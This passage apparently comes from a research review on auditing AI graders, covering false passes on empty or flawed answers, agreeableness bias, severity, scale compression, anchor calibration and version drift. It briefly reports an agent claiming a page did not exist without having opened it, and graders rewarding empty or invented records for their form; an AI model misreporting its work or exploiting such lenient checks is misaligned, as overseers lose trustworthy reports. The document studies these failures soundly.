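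Zhao and colleagues repaired the fault by retraining Qwen2.5 7B, which had passed 12.6% of the content-free answers. They used 160,000 ordinary graded answers and 20,000 near-empty ones labelled as wrong, which included none of the ten test answers. The retrained grader is the Master-RM in the table. Most of the gain seems to have come from the ordinary examples, since an earlier grader trained on those alone passed only 1.1% on average. The near-empty examples mainly improved the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. A simpler repair, leaving the question out of the grader's prompt, cut Qwen2.5 72B's pass rate on primary-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

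A zero check isn't enough on its own, because a grader that failed every answer would get a perfect score on it. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family came close to this. It passed fewer content-free answers than any of the larger models in the family, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human ones barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.10).

Pairwise graders also have a zero reference: a pair of identical answers, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 identical pairs of ordinary text and 80 identical pairs of blanks. It called a tie on all 40 text pairs and picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs. Pooling the two kinds would give a false-preference rate of 67% and hide the difference between them.

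The choice of zero reference can determine whether a grader appears to work at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the grader of a benchmark in which AI agents collect records. This grader was a program with fixed rules, not a language model. It gave 0.648 to an empty file with tidy accompanying paperwork and 0.987 to the correct records. With the empty file as the zero reference, the grader appears to score bad work too high but still distinguish it from good work. A file of invented records also scored 0.987, and with that file as the zero reference, the gain is zero. The program checked the form of the submission but did not compare the records with the true ones.

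### Wrong answers that look right

An empty answer tests whether the grader detects that there is nothing to mark. Most wrong answers from current models are fluent and mostly sound, and are harder to catch. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that graders identified completely incorrect answers better than partly incorrect ones, and that some accepted dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure".

Mathematics provides outputs whose correct score is known to be zero, because a proof with a fatal gap is wrong however well it reads. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, asked for a proof of a false statement, so no proof of it could be right. Human markers gave the attempts 0.0 out of 1, while nearly every leading AI grader gave them about 0.9.

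That was a single problem, chosen as a striking failure. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) comes closer to measuring an error rate. The researchers had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of the two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven, a false-pass rate of about 15%. It had scored above 90% on a general proof-grading benchmark.

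A 15% false-pass rate matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct and the grader passes all of them. It will also pass about 140 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the proofs it passes will be correct. *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from current mathematical research, measured this share. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that an AI grader had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. These percentages alone don't give the false-pass rate, because they also depend on how many of the original proofs were correct.

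Repeating the grading doesn't expose a mistake of this kind. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that human markers gave 1 point out of 7. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times under each of two prompts. Its average mark was 2.94 with the shorter prompt. With the fuller prompt, which included a rubric, it gave full credit on every rubric line and 7 points all 16 times.

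Sometimes the grader lacks the information it needs to find the error. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent searching a company's documents reported that a certain page did not exist. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it, as the log of its searches would have shown. Kimi K2.6 scored the report 0.90 and ChatGPT 5.5 scored it 0.85, but both saw only the question and the agent's prose. A better model would have the same problem without the log, so the remedy here is to give the log to the grader.

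The error can also change direction within one study. *GTBench* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade proofs in graph theory. Human experts accepted none of Llama 3.3 70B's proofs, so they serve as zero references, and GPT-4o passed 9% of them. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote out its reasoning step by step, GPT-4o passed none of its proofs, while the experts put its accuracy at 18%, so the grader failed a span check. An auditor who had tested only the Llama proofs would have concluded that the grader was lenient.

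Even a good grader may be weakest near the bottom of the scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared Google's ProofAutoGrader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's average grades per model correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. It most often confused "incorrect" and "partial" solutions, and a reference solution known to deserve zero would fall in that range.

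### Both ends: feedback on 366 student programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) published the fullest test of graders on both valid and invalid outputs in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models then graded all the feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those models. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 were invalid, either because the suggestion was wrong or because it referred to code that wasn't there.

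Most graders passed more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders.

Overall accuracy conceals the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader that passed everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid comments, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Its accuracy on this mix of comments would be about 82%, lower than that of a grader that passed everything, even though its Youden's J of 0.37 means that its verdicts were much more informative.

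The equation for pass/fail graders shows how agreeableness affects reported results. A grader with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has an offset of 0.75 and a gain of 0.21. Among the six labelled models, GPT-4 had the lowest true share of valid comments, 86.5%, and Claude 3 Opus the highest, 95.4%. This grader would be expected to report 93.2% for GPT-4 and 95.0% for Opus, shrinking the gap from 8.9 points to 1.9. The figure for Opus is nearly correct only because its true share happens to lie near the crossing point. For a model whose comments were valid only half the time, the grader would be expected to report 85.5%.

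With a simple majority vote of the 14 graders, the largest error on any of the six models was 14.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single grader. Much of that error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing these reduced it to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if any four graders object, reduced it to 2.8 points but caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments.

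Jain and colleagues then corrected the bias with a regression. They had 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of a feedback writer with a grader. They modelled each rate with the pass/fail equation, taking the writer's share of valid comments as the true accuracy. The unknowns were 14 valid shares, one per writer, and 28 error rates, two per grader. The regression searched for the 42 values that best reproduced the pass rates, but it also penalized departures from values established with human labels, most heavily for specificity.

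The human labels are essential. Without them the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can result from either good feedback or a lenient grader. Adding graders doesn't help, because their leniency is also unknown. With labels for one writer, the regression did as well as the best voting scheme, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

The paper presents that last figure, 1.2 points, as a maximum error, but it is an average. Only six writers had labels, so calibrating on five left one to test on, and the errors were averaged over the six ways of choosing that one. The six were also much alike, and five of them had valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing, without a grader, that each left-out writer would match the average of the other five would miss by about 2.3 points on average. The regression beats that guess, but the test doesn't show that it would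 work for a much weaker model. The regression also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every writer, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Benchmarks for graders

Several benchmarks test graders on answers with an objective key, and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the items are. On VerifyBench-Hard, the harder version of the set in the table above, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracies of 88.8% for o1 and 84.3% for GPT-4o, compared with about 95% on the ordinary version. On RewardBench 2, which includes mathematics, factual questions and precise instructions, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports accuracies from 69% for Claude 3 Haiku to 87% for Qwen3 32B. All of these models are old. On an easier task, checking answers to questions about long documents, every grader that *DocScope* (2026) tested reached at least 96% against 150 human-labelled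 cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached 97.3%.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two error rates and can hide a weak area. Usami and colleagues tested two Qwen models on 102 items from RewardBench 2, pairing each correct answer once with an exact copy of itself and once with a wrong answer of similar length. Neither model chose one copy over the other. Under a neutral prompt, they chose the correct answer over the wrong one 82% and 87% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced these rates to 59% and 79%, counting ties as misses. On a further 485 items, another Qwen model met the researchers' overall standard under both prompts, but it chose correctly in only 58 of 154 cases on the items about following precise instructions under the stricter prompt.

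Some of the accuracy may also come from shortcuts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. On pairs from five public datasets, these predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent graders from scoring well by preferring long answers. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a grader can score above chance by preferring short answers.

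Leading models do better on these tests than smaller open ones, but they tend to fail on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. Together, the six were equivalent to about 1.9 independent graders. Adding five open models, which were less accurate, raised this to 3.8. Agreement among several leading models that an answer is correct is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be, and a poor substitute for an answer key.

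Benchmarks seldom report a span check by itself, but *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, does. Three graders marked model answers written by the experts, without being told that they were model answers. Their verdicts were correct on 82.7% to 89.9% of the marking criteria. Graders that gave a verdict directly did slightly better than those that first wrote out their reasoning.

### A correct answer and its altered copies

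A grader may pass one answer and fail another because they differ in length or style. Matched pairs remove this problem. The auditor takes an answer known to be correct, changes one fact to make it wrong, and has the grader mark both versions.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tested ChatGPT on correct and altered versions of a student chemistry experiment, the synthesis of adipic acid. The correct version reported measurements that Lavinda, a chemist, had verified. The five altered versions contained an impossible yield, a wrong melting point, too little of one reagent, litres in place of millilitres, and a misread spectrum. Lavinda gave each version to the free website in a separate conversation and asked for an evaluation.

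ChatGPT at first caught three of the five alterations. It missed the reagent shortage and the volume given in litres. In the second case, it accepted 2.75 litres of the starting material, concluded that another ingredient must have run out first, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. After Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong with the results, ChatGPT found both errors it had missed. When then asked to check every line, it found nothing new.

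ChatGPT recognised the mistaken unit but still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the correct figure was about 55.5%. Prompting for errors also led it to question sound data. In the verified version, ChatGPT calculated the yield correctly at first, but began to raise speculative doubts after the teaching assistant's supposed complaint.

This is a pilot with six conversations, each run once. The underlying model is unknown, Lavinda alone coded the replies while knowing which version was which, and some of the altered versions changed more than one detail. Detecting three out of five altered versions is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15% to 95%. Because only one version was correct, the pilot provides almost no evidence about how often ChatGPT would reject good work. The pilot is useful as a design that others could run on hundreds of cases.

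*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports a larger test on scientific claims. Human annotators identified which small edits made a claim go beyond its evidence and which preserved its meaning. Seven graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that preserved meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. They were about 12 points better at detecting edits that extended a claim to more situations than edits that made it more confident. The annotators established the direction of each change but not the score either version deserved, so the experiment tests whether a grader responds to a real difference but cannot measure the grader's offset.

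### Errors in the answer key

All of these tests treat the key as correct. If some of the "wrong" answers are in fact right, a good grader will pass them and appear lenient:

apparent false-pass rate = (1 − k) × true false-pass rate + k × sensitivity

Here k is the share of answers labeled wrong in the answer key that are actually right. If the grader's sensitivity is 95%, its true false-pass rate is 2% and k is 5%, the apparent false-pass rate is about 6.7%. Most of that measured error would come from mistakes in the answer key.

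A k of 5% is realistic. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) rechecked two benchmarks made of sentence pairs, each with one sentence that is supposed to be acceptable and one that is not. Native speakers did not support the official label on 19 of 348 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of 1,693 Quebec French pairs (6.6%). If the speakers are right, a perfect judge of English would score 94.5% on that sample, and any judge that scores higher must share some of the key's mistakes.

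Language models were poor at finding these faults. When they chose the better sentence in each pair, their choices nearly always matched the official label, and they found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs. A single native speaker found 47%. The models found more when they rated each sentence separately, but they also flagged 5% to 23% of the sound pairs, so cleaning the benchmark this way would remove many good items.

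When an automated grader and a human disagree about a proof, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the automated verdicts differed from the human ones on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 45 apparent false passes and 76 apparent false fails. The researchers had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict, and its verdict matched the automated one on 18. This suggests that many of the disputes were not clear-cut, but it doesn't show that the human markers were wrong in those 18 cases, because language models share errors.

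The grading scale was part of the problem. Of the 45 apparent false passes, 32 were proofs that human markers had given 4 or 5 points out of 7, which makes them poor zero references. The automated graders could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to score each of these proofs as either a clear fail or a pass.

Span references can be doubtful as well. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the expert answers in *L2-Bench* to answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 51.3% of the time. The expert answers may really have failed some of the criteria that the graders marked as unmet.

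### How many wrong answers are enough?

Suppose a grader marks 60 wrong answers and passes none. If its true false-pass rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when r = 4.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the false-pass rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of wrong answers gives approximately the same limit. Usami and colleagues give the corresponding limit for their 102 identical pairs as 2.9%. A limit of 1% would require 299 wrong answers with no passes.

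The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Sixteen gradings of the same proof count as one wrong answer, and 60 copies of an answer with trivial changes count as little more than one. The result also applies only to the mixture of errors tested. If the 60 answers are split equally among six kinds of error, there are ten of each. Even if the grader passes none of the ten, its false-pass rate for that kind of error could still be as high as 26%.

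## Audits against human scores: severity, compressed scales and version changes

Right and wrong answers give reference values only for the two ends of a scale. Checking how a grader scores essays that deserve a mark in between also requires reference values for those marks, which have to come from human markers. Researchers in educational testing have studied how human markers differ for about a century, and they call a marker's tendency to score lower than the reference *severity*.

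Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied their methods to automated graders. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. An ENEM essay mark is the sum of five component scores and runs from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from four sets in the ASAP corpus, which the Hewlett Foundation released for a competition in 2012. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through. Each model marked each of its essays three times.

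The Portuguese ENEM essays each have one mark, taken from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave it. The English ASAP essays each have marks from two trained raters who worked independently. Both sets can show how far the automated graders differ from one another, but only the ASAP essays allow a check on the human marks.

Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, pre-registered the audit, which means fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data. The dated plan stayed in the author's own files until after data collection, so outsiders can't confirm its date. Sunkavalli added the tests of remedies later.

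### The severity of the 12 graders

On the same ENEM essays, the graders' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points (95% interval 212 to 226). Eleven of the twelve graders were harsher than the human markers, but their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows seven of the graders. The last column gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) with the average difference removed, calculated by subtracting the square of the average difference from the square of the error and taking the square root.

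| Grader | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
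| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation but differ by 149 points on the average essay. The formula for the correlation explains why:

correlation = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

A correlation is the same for any offset and any positive gain. The covariance and standard deviations depend on how far each score lies from the average of its set. Subtracting 189 points from every score lowers the average by 189 too, so those distances stay the same. Multiplying every score by a positive gain multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same number, which cancels.

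Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when one set of scores is higher or more spread out than the other. The human marks on ENEM essays have a standard deviation of about 180 points. A grader that gave every essay exactly 189 points less than the human mark would have an ordinary correlation of 1 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.64. Random disagreement could also produce 0.64, so the average difference needs to be reported separately.

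Two trained human raters provide a comparison for the 219 points. On the ASAP essays, their average marks differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the averages of the eleven graders spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters. All eleven graders were harsher than the human raters on all four essay sets.

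Some automated graders are more generous than human graders. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports one such study, and the automated marks on the Polish legal exam described earlier were also generous. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models rating search results overestimated their relevance far more often than they underestimated it.

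Severity also depends on the instructions, so a severity figure describes a model together with its rubric and scale. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the graders kept nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient, but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably. Asking for a single ENEM mark instead of five component scores moved individual graders by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students and the models was 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100.

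How human marks are processed can affect an audit's result as much as the grader does. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several graders with human raters on essays by learners of English. They averaged the raters' marks and rounded to a whole level. Nearly 47% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding these up raised the labels by about 0.23 levels on average. One grader, Perplexity's Decider, was 0.46 levels too harsh when halves were rounded up, 0.23 against the unrounded averages, and not harsh when halves were rounded down.

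Severity clearly matters for pass marks, but Sunkavalli could not show that it matters for choosing between graders. In a planned test, Sunkavalli ranked the graders by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, then removed each grader's severity, estimated on a separate half of the essays, and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029. With so many pairs, a swap would need to exceed 0.107 to stand out from chance, so the test could have missed any reversal smaller than that.

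Marking each essay several times didn't improve accuracy. Nine graders were consistent enough on a single run by the usual standard, and the other three needed two runs. Measured against one trained rater's marks, the second rater was more accurate than the best grader on three of the four ASAP sets.

A marker's overall impression can also influence the component scores, which researchers call halo. In the planned comparison, automated graders showed slightly more halo than trained humans. A later check using the same essays for both groups reversed that result, so it is still unclear which group shows more. For six of the cheaper graders, asking for each component score in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

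### Compressed scales and regression to the mean

An average difference equals the offset only if the gain is 1. Sunkavalli therefore split the ENEM essays into fifths by their human marks. The graders averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth and 216 points below them on the strongest. This looks like a gain well below 1, which researchers call scale compression.

Much of that pattern can arise even with a perfect grader, because the human marks contain errors. Some essays reach the top fifth because they are excellent and others because a marker was generous. A grader that gives every essay the score it deserves will therefore appear harsh on the top fifth and, for the same reason, lenient on the bottom fifth. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

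The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human marks, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between essays:

reliability = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the marking errors)

Suppose the true values have a variance of 80 and the marking errors a variance of 20, so the reliability is 0.8. Essays with human marks 100 points above the mean then have true values that average 80 points above the mean. A perfect grader would therefore score these essays an average of 20 points below their human marks.

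The same thing happens in a regression of the grader's scores on the human marks. The slope of an ordinary regression line is the covariance divided by the variance of the human marks. Marking errors that are unrelated to the grader's scores add nothing to the covariance, but they do add to the variance:

expected slope = gain × reliability

With a true gain of 1, the line's slope is 80/100, or 0.8. If the grader and the humans both average 500 points, the line must pass through (500, 500), so it meets the vertical axis at 500 − 0.8 × 500 = 100. The auditor would report an offset of 100 and a gain of 0.8, although the grader's true offset is 0 and its true gain is 1.

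Noise in the human marks could explain some or all of the ENEM pattern, depending on how reliable the marks are. With a standard deviation of 180, the average human marks in the top and bottom fifths should be roughly 500 points apart. The graders' error changed by 278 points over that distance, so their scores rose by only about 222, an apparent gain of 0.44. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.7, the actual gain would be about 0.63. If their reliability were 0.44, the actual gain would be 1, meaning no compression. Nobody can calculate the reliability from a single mark per essay, and Sunkavalli treats the ENEM figures as upper bounds.

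The ASAP essays allow a better test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's mark but compared the graders' scores with the second rater's marks. Some weak essays still end up in the top group because the first rater marked them generously, but that generosity doesn't affect the second rater's marks. If the two raters' errors are independent, the second rater's marks in each group average out to the true values, apart from that rater's severity.

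On two of the four sets, all eleven graders became harsher as the essays improved. The median slope was −0.72 on a scale with a 5-point range and −3.28 on one with a 12-point range. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range. An auditor therefore can't assume that graders will compress scores on a new essay set.

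Medical scores can also serve as a control. In the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had several models score 597 drawings, about 100 at each score. Of the 97 drawings labelled 0, GPT-5 scored 57 as a 1, and of the 100 labelled 5, it scored 60 as a 4.

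On a scale from 0 to 5, any error at either end must be towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image-recognition model they had trained on human scores from the same survey. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 seems to compress the scale more than the trained model, but by much less than the raw counts suggest.

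GPT-5 hardly distinguished drawings labelled 4 from those labelled 5, giving the top score to 26 of the former and only 22 of the latter. Stretching its scores would not restore that distinction, so compression doesn't explain this part of its error. Showing it 30 scored examples, five at each level, raised its accuracy on drawings labelled 5 from 22% to 52%, but accuracy on drawings labelled 0, the ones most likely to indicate impairment, rose only from 35% to 41%.

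A narrow spread of scores is weaker evidence of compression. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B's scores for essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, stayed close to the average, while human scores used the full range. But scoring errors widen the spread of human scores. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.8, a perfect grader's scores would have a standard deviation about 11% smaller. Graders can also bunch their scores at one end. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that people or models had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected answers scored only slightly lower.

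### Estimating the gain with an unreliable reference

Deming regression, named after the statistician W. Edwards Deming, fits a line when both sets of measurements contain errors. Ordinary regression assumes that the values on the horizontal axis are exact and attributes all the scatter to the vertical axis. Deming regression divides the scatter between the two axes in a proportion that the user supplies. Its slope is:

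gain = [V − δU + √((V − δU)² + 4δC²)] / 2C

Here U is the variance of the human marks, V is the variance of the grader's scores, C is the covariance of the two, and δ (delta) is the variance of the grader's random errors divided by the variance of the human marking errors.

In the earlier example, U is 100 and C is 80. If the grader's errors also have a variance of 20, V is 100 and δ is 1. The formula then gives 160/160 = 1, which is the correct gain.

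Choosing δ is the hard part. An auditor might estimate the grader's errors by running it repeatedly on the same essays. Many graders give almost the same score every time, which would suggest a δ near 0. The formula then reduces to V/C, or 100/80, and the auditor would report a gain of 1.25 for a grader whose gain is 1.

It is a mistake to leave out errors that recur every time the grader scores the same essay. A grader may always overrate a particular essay, perhaps because of its topic. Such errors vary from essay to essay, so they scatter the points around the line just as run-to-run noise does. They could matter a lot. In Sunkavalli's ENEM data, disagreements between graders over particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for differences between repeated runs.

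Deming regression also assumes that human and grader scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and that their errors are unrelated. If human raters and the grader both give too much credit to long essays, the formula treats that shared error as part of the true value.

With two human marks per essay, the auditor can avoid choosing δ:

gain = covariance of the grader with rater 1 / covariance of rater 2 with rater 1

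In the example this is 80/80 = 1. The first rater's errors drop out of both covariances for the same reason as in Sunkavalli's check. The result is the grader's gain relative to the second rater's, so it equals the true gain only if the second rater uses the scale correctly. The two raters' errors must also be independent.

A second set of marks can also be used to estimate how much rater error lowers a grader's apparent gain. If two raters are equally reliable, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of either one. On the ASAP sets, this correlation was between 0.62 and 0.77, so an ordinary regression against one rater would make a grader with a gain of 1 appear to have a gain in that range. Averaging the two marks would raise the apparent gain to between about 0.77 and 0.87, still well below the true value.

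### Correcting scores with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed group of reference items that the auditor can score again whenever the grader changes. Sunkavalli tested how well anchors with human marks could correct the graders. Each of the 200 trials used up to 100 ENEM essays to estimate a correction and 400 others to test it. The table gives the typical error averaged over all twelve graders, and the results for Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders, with a pass mark of 600.

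| Correction, using 100 anchor essays | Typical error | Essays wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Remove the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear correction | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match the full distribution of human marks | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the reduction in error came from removing the average difference, which took few essays. Ten anchors reduced the error to 167 points, and 30 reduced it to 162. The uncertainty in an estimated average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of anchors, so with a scatter of about 160 points, ten anchors leave an uncertainty of about 50 points and 100 leave about 16. Because errors add as squares, an uncertainty of 16 points hardly affects the total.

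The remaining error of 160 points is large. Giving every essay the human average would produce a typical error of 180 points, the standard deviation of the human marks, so 160 is a modest improvement. Llama 3.3 70B's average was close to the human one, but its scatter was 181 points even after removing the difference in averages, no better than giving every essay the human average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest grader but had the smallest scatter, 153 points.

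The linear correction can't do much better with more anchors, because the correlation limits it:

smallest error from a linear correction = standard deviation of human marks × √(1 − correlation²)

The average correlation was about 0.515, which implies an error of 154 points, the same as Sunkavalli measured. Some of this error comes from the human marks. If their reliability were 0.7, even a perfect grader would appear to be off by about 99 points.

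The correlation also seems to explain why matching the full distribution gave a poor result, although Sunkavalli attributes it to overfitting. Even with unlimited anchors, giving the grader's scores the same spread as the human marks should produce an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or 177 points. A linear correction that minimises error pulls uncertain scores towards the average, leaving about half the spread of the human marks. Matching the distribution restores the spread but makes individual scores less accurate.

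Correcting for Nova Lite's severity reduced wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders should decide passes and fails alone, even after calibration. On one ASAP set, with the second rater's marks as the reference and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, uncorrected graders wrongly failed 11% to 86% of essays, compared with 4% for the first human rater.

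### When a new version replaces the grader

Companies regularly replace their models, so a developer who keeps using "the same" grader may in effect have a different one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays. Positive numbers in the middle column mean the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of grader | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
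|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would plausibly produce across five comparisons. Some were increases and others decreases, even within the Claude Sonnet family. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered a school's average mark on the same essays by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations. Sunkavalli reached all the models through Amazon's hosting service, and a change in how the service ran a model could have contributed to these differences.

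Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human marks stays the same. The data refuted this, since agreement, measured by kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases. Someone who tracked only agreement would have seen a change in those four cases, but not whether the new grader was harsher or by how much.

Rescoring a small anchor set gives both answers. Sunkavalli's monitor has the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays and tests whether the average difference is zero. It raised a false alarm about 5% of the time and detected each of the four larger shifts with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. For an 80% chance of detection, the number needed is roughly:

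anchors needed = 7.8 × (standard deviation of the score changes / size of the shift)²

In the audit, the standard deviation of the changes across essays ranged from 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 50, detecting a shift of 20 points requires about 49 essays, and detecting a shift of 10 points requires about 196.

This monitor compares the two versions with each other, so it needs no human marks. But it does need the old version's scores, which the developer should save in advance. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study, and after that nobody with a similar account could have used it to rescore anything. A routine check on 12 fixed essays revealed the loss.

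The developer needs human marks to correct the new version. Recalibrating with 100 human-marked anchors for each version reduced the spurious drop of 133 points to 0.1 points on average. A single recalibration would be within about 13 points of the right value 95% of the time.

### Expert marks as the reference

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five models, all now old, on four benchmarks, with several versions of the grading prompt. They took expert marks as the ground truth. The figures below are average absolute errors for the best combination of model and prompt, as a share of the score range.

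| Task | Source of the expert marks | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| School students' essays | Two or three trained raters per essay | 11.9% |
| Attempts to make models behave harmfully | Three people per response | 9.8% |
| Written biology answers | Three biologists with doctorates per answer | 12.0% |
| Ordering DNA through an online service | One biologist with a doctorate per attempt | 3.8% |

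The simplest prompt, which gives the model the full rubric in a single request, generally worked best. With it, GPT-4.1 was about 3 percentage points more accurate than non-expert humans on the essays. On biology its lead was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual markers. Each comparison included only three non-experts. GPT-4.1 marked 47 essays for about $0.19, compared with about $300 for a person.

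An absolute error doesn't distinguish severity from compression or random scatter. An error of 12% could come from a grader that is always 12% too harsh, which an anchor set would largely fix. It could also come from a grader that is right on average but unpredictable, which no calibration would fix. Dev and colleagues also plotted whether each grader's marks were too high or too low on average, but did not estimate a gain.

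When several experts mark the same answer, their disagreements show how much of the measured error might come from the reference scores. The DNA task has the lowest error, but only one expert marked each attempt, so that check isn't possible there.

Expert markers may also know conventions that the rubric leaves out. Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders with human ratings on nine sets of outputs, seven of them scored in ordered levels. On six of those seven, all three ordinary language models gave lower scores than the human raters. The models used the researchers' own versions of the rubrics, while the raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions. The researchers suggest that unwritten conventions could explain the lower scores, though they didn't test this. If so, human marks show how trained people apply a scale in practice, and a model may differ from them even when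 it follows the written rubric correctly.

### Another model's scores as the reference

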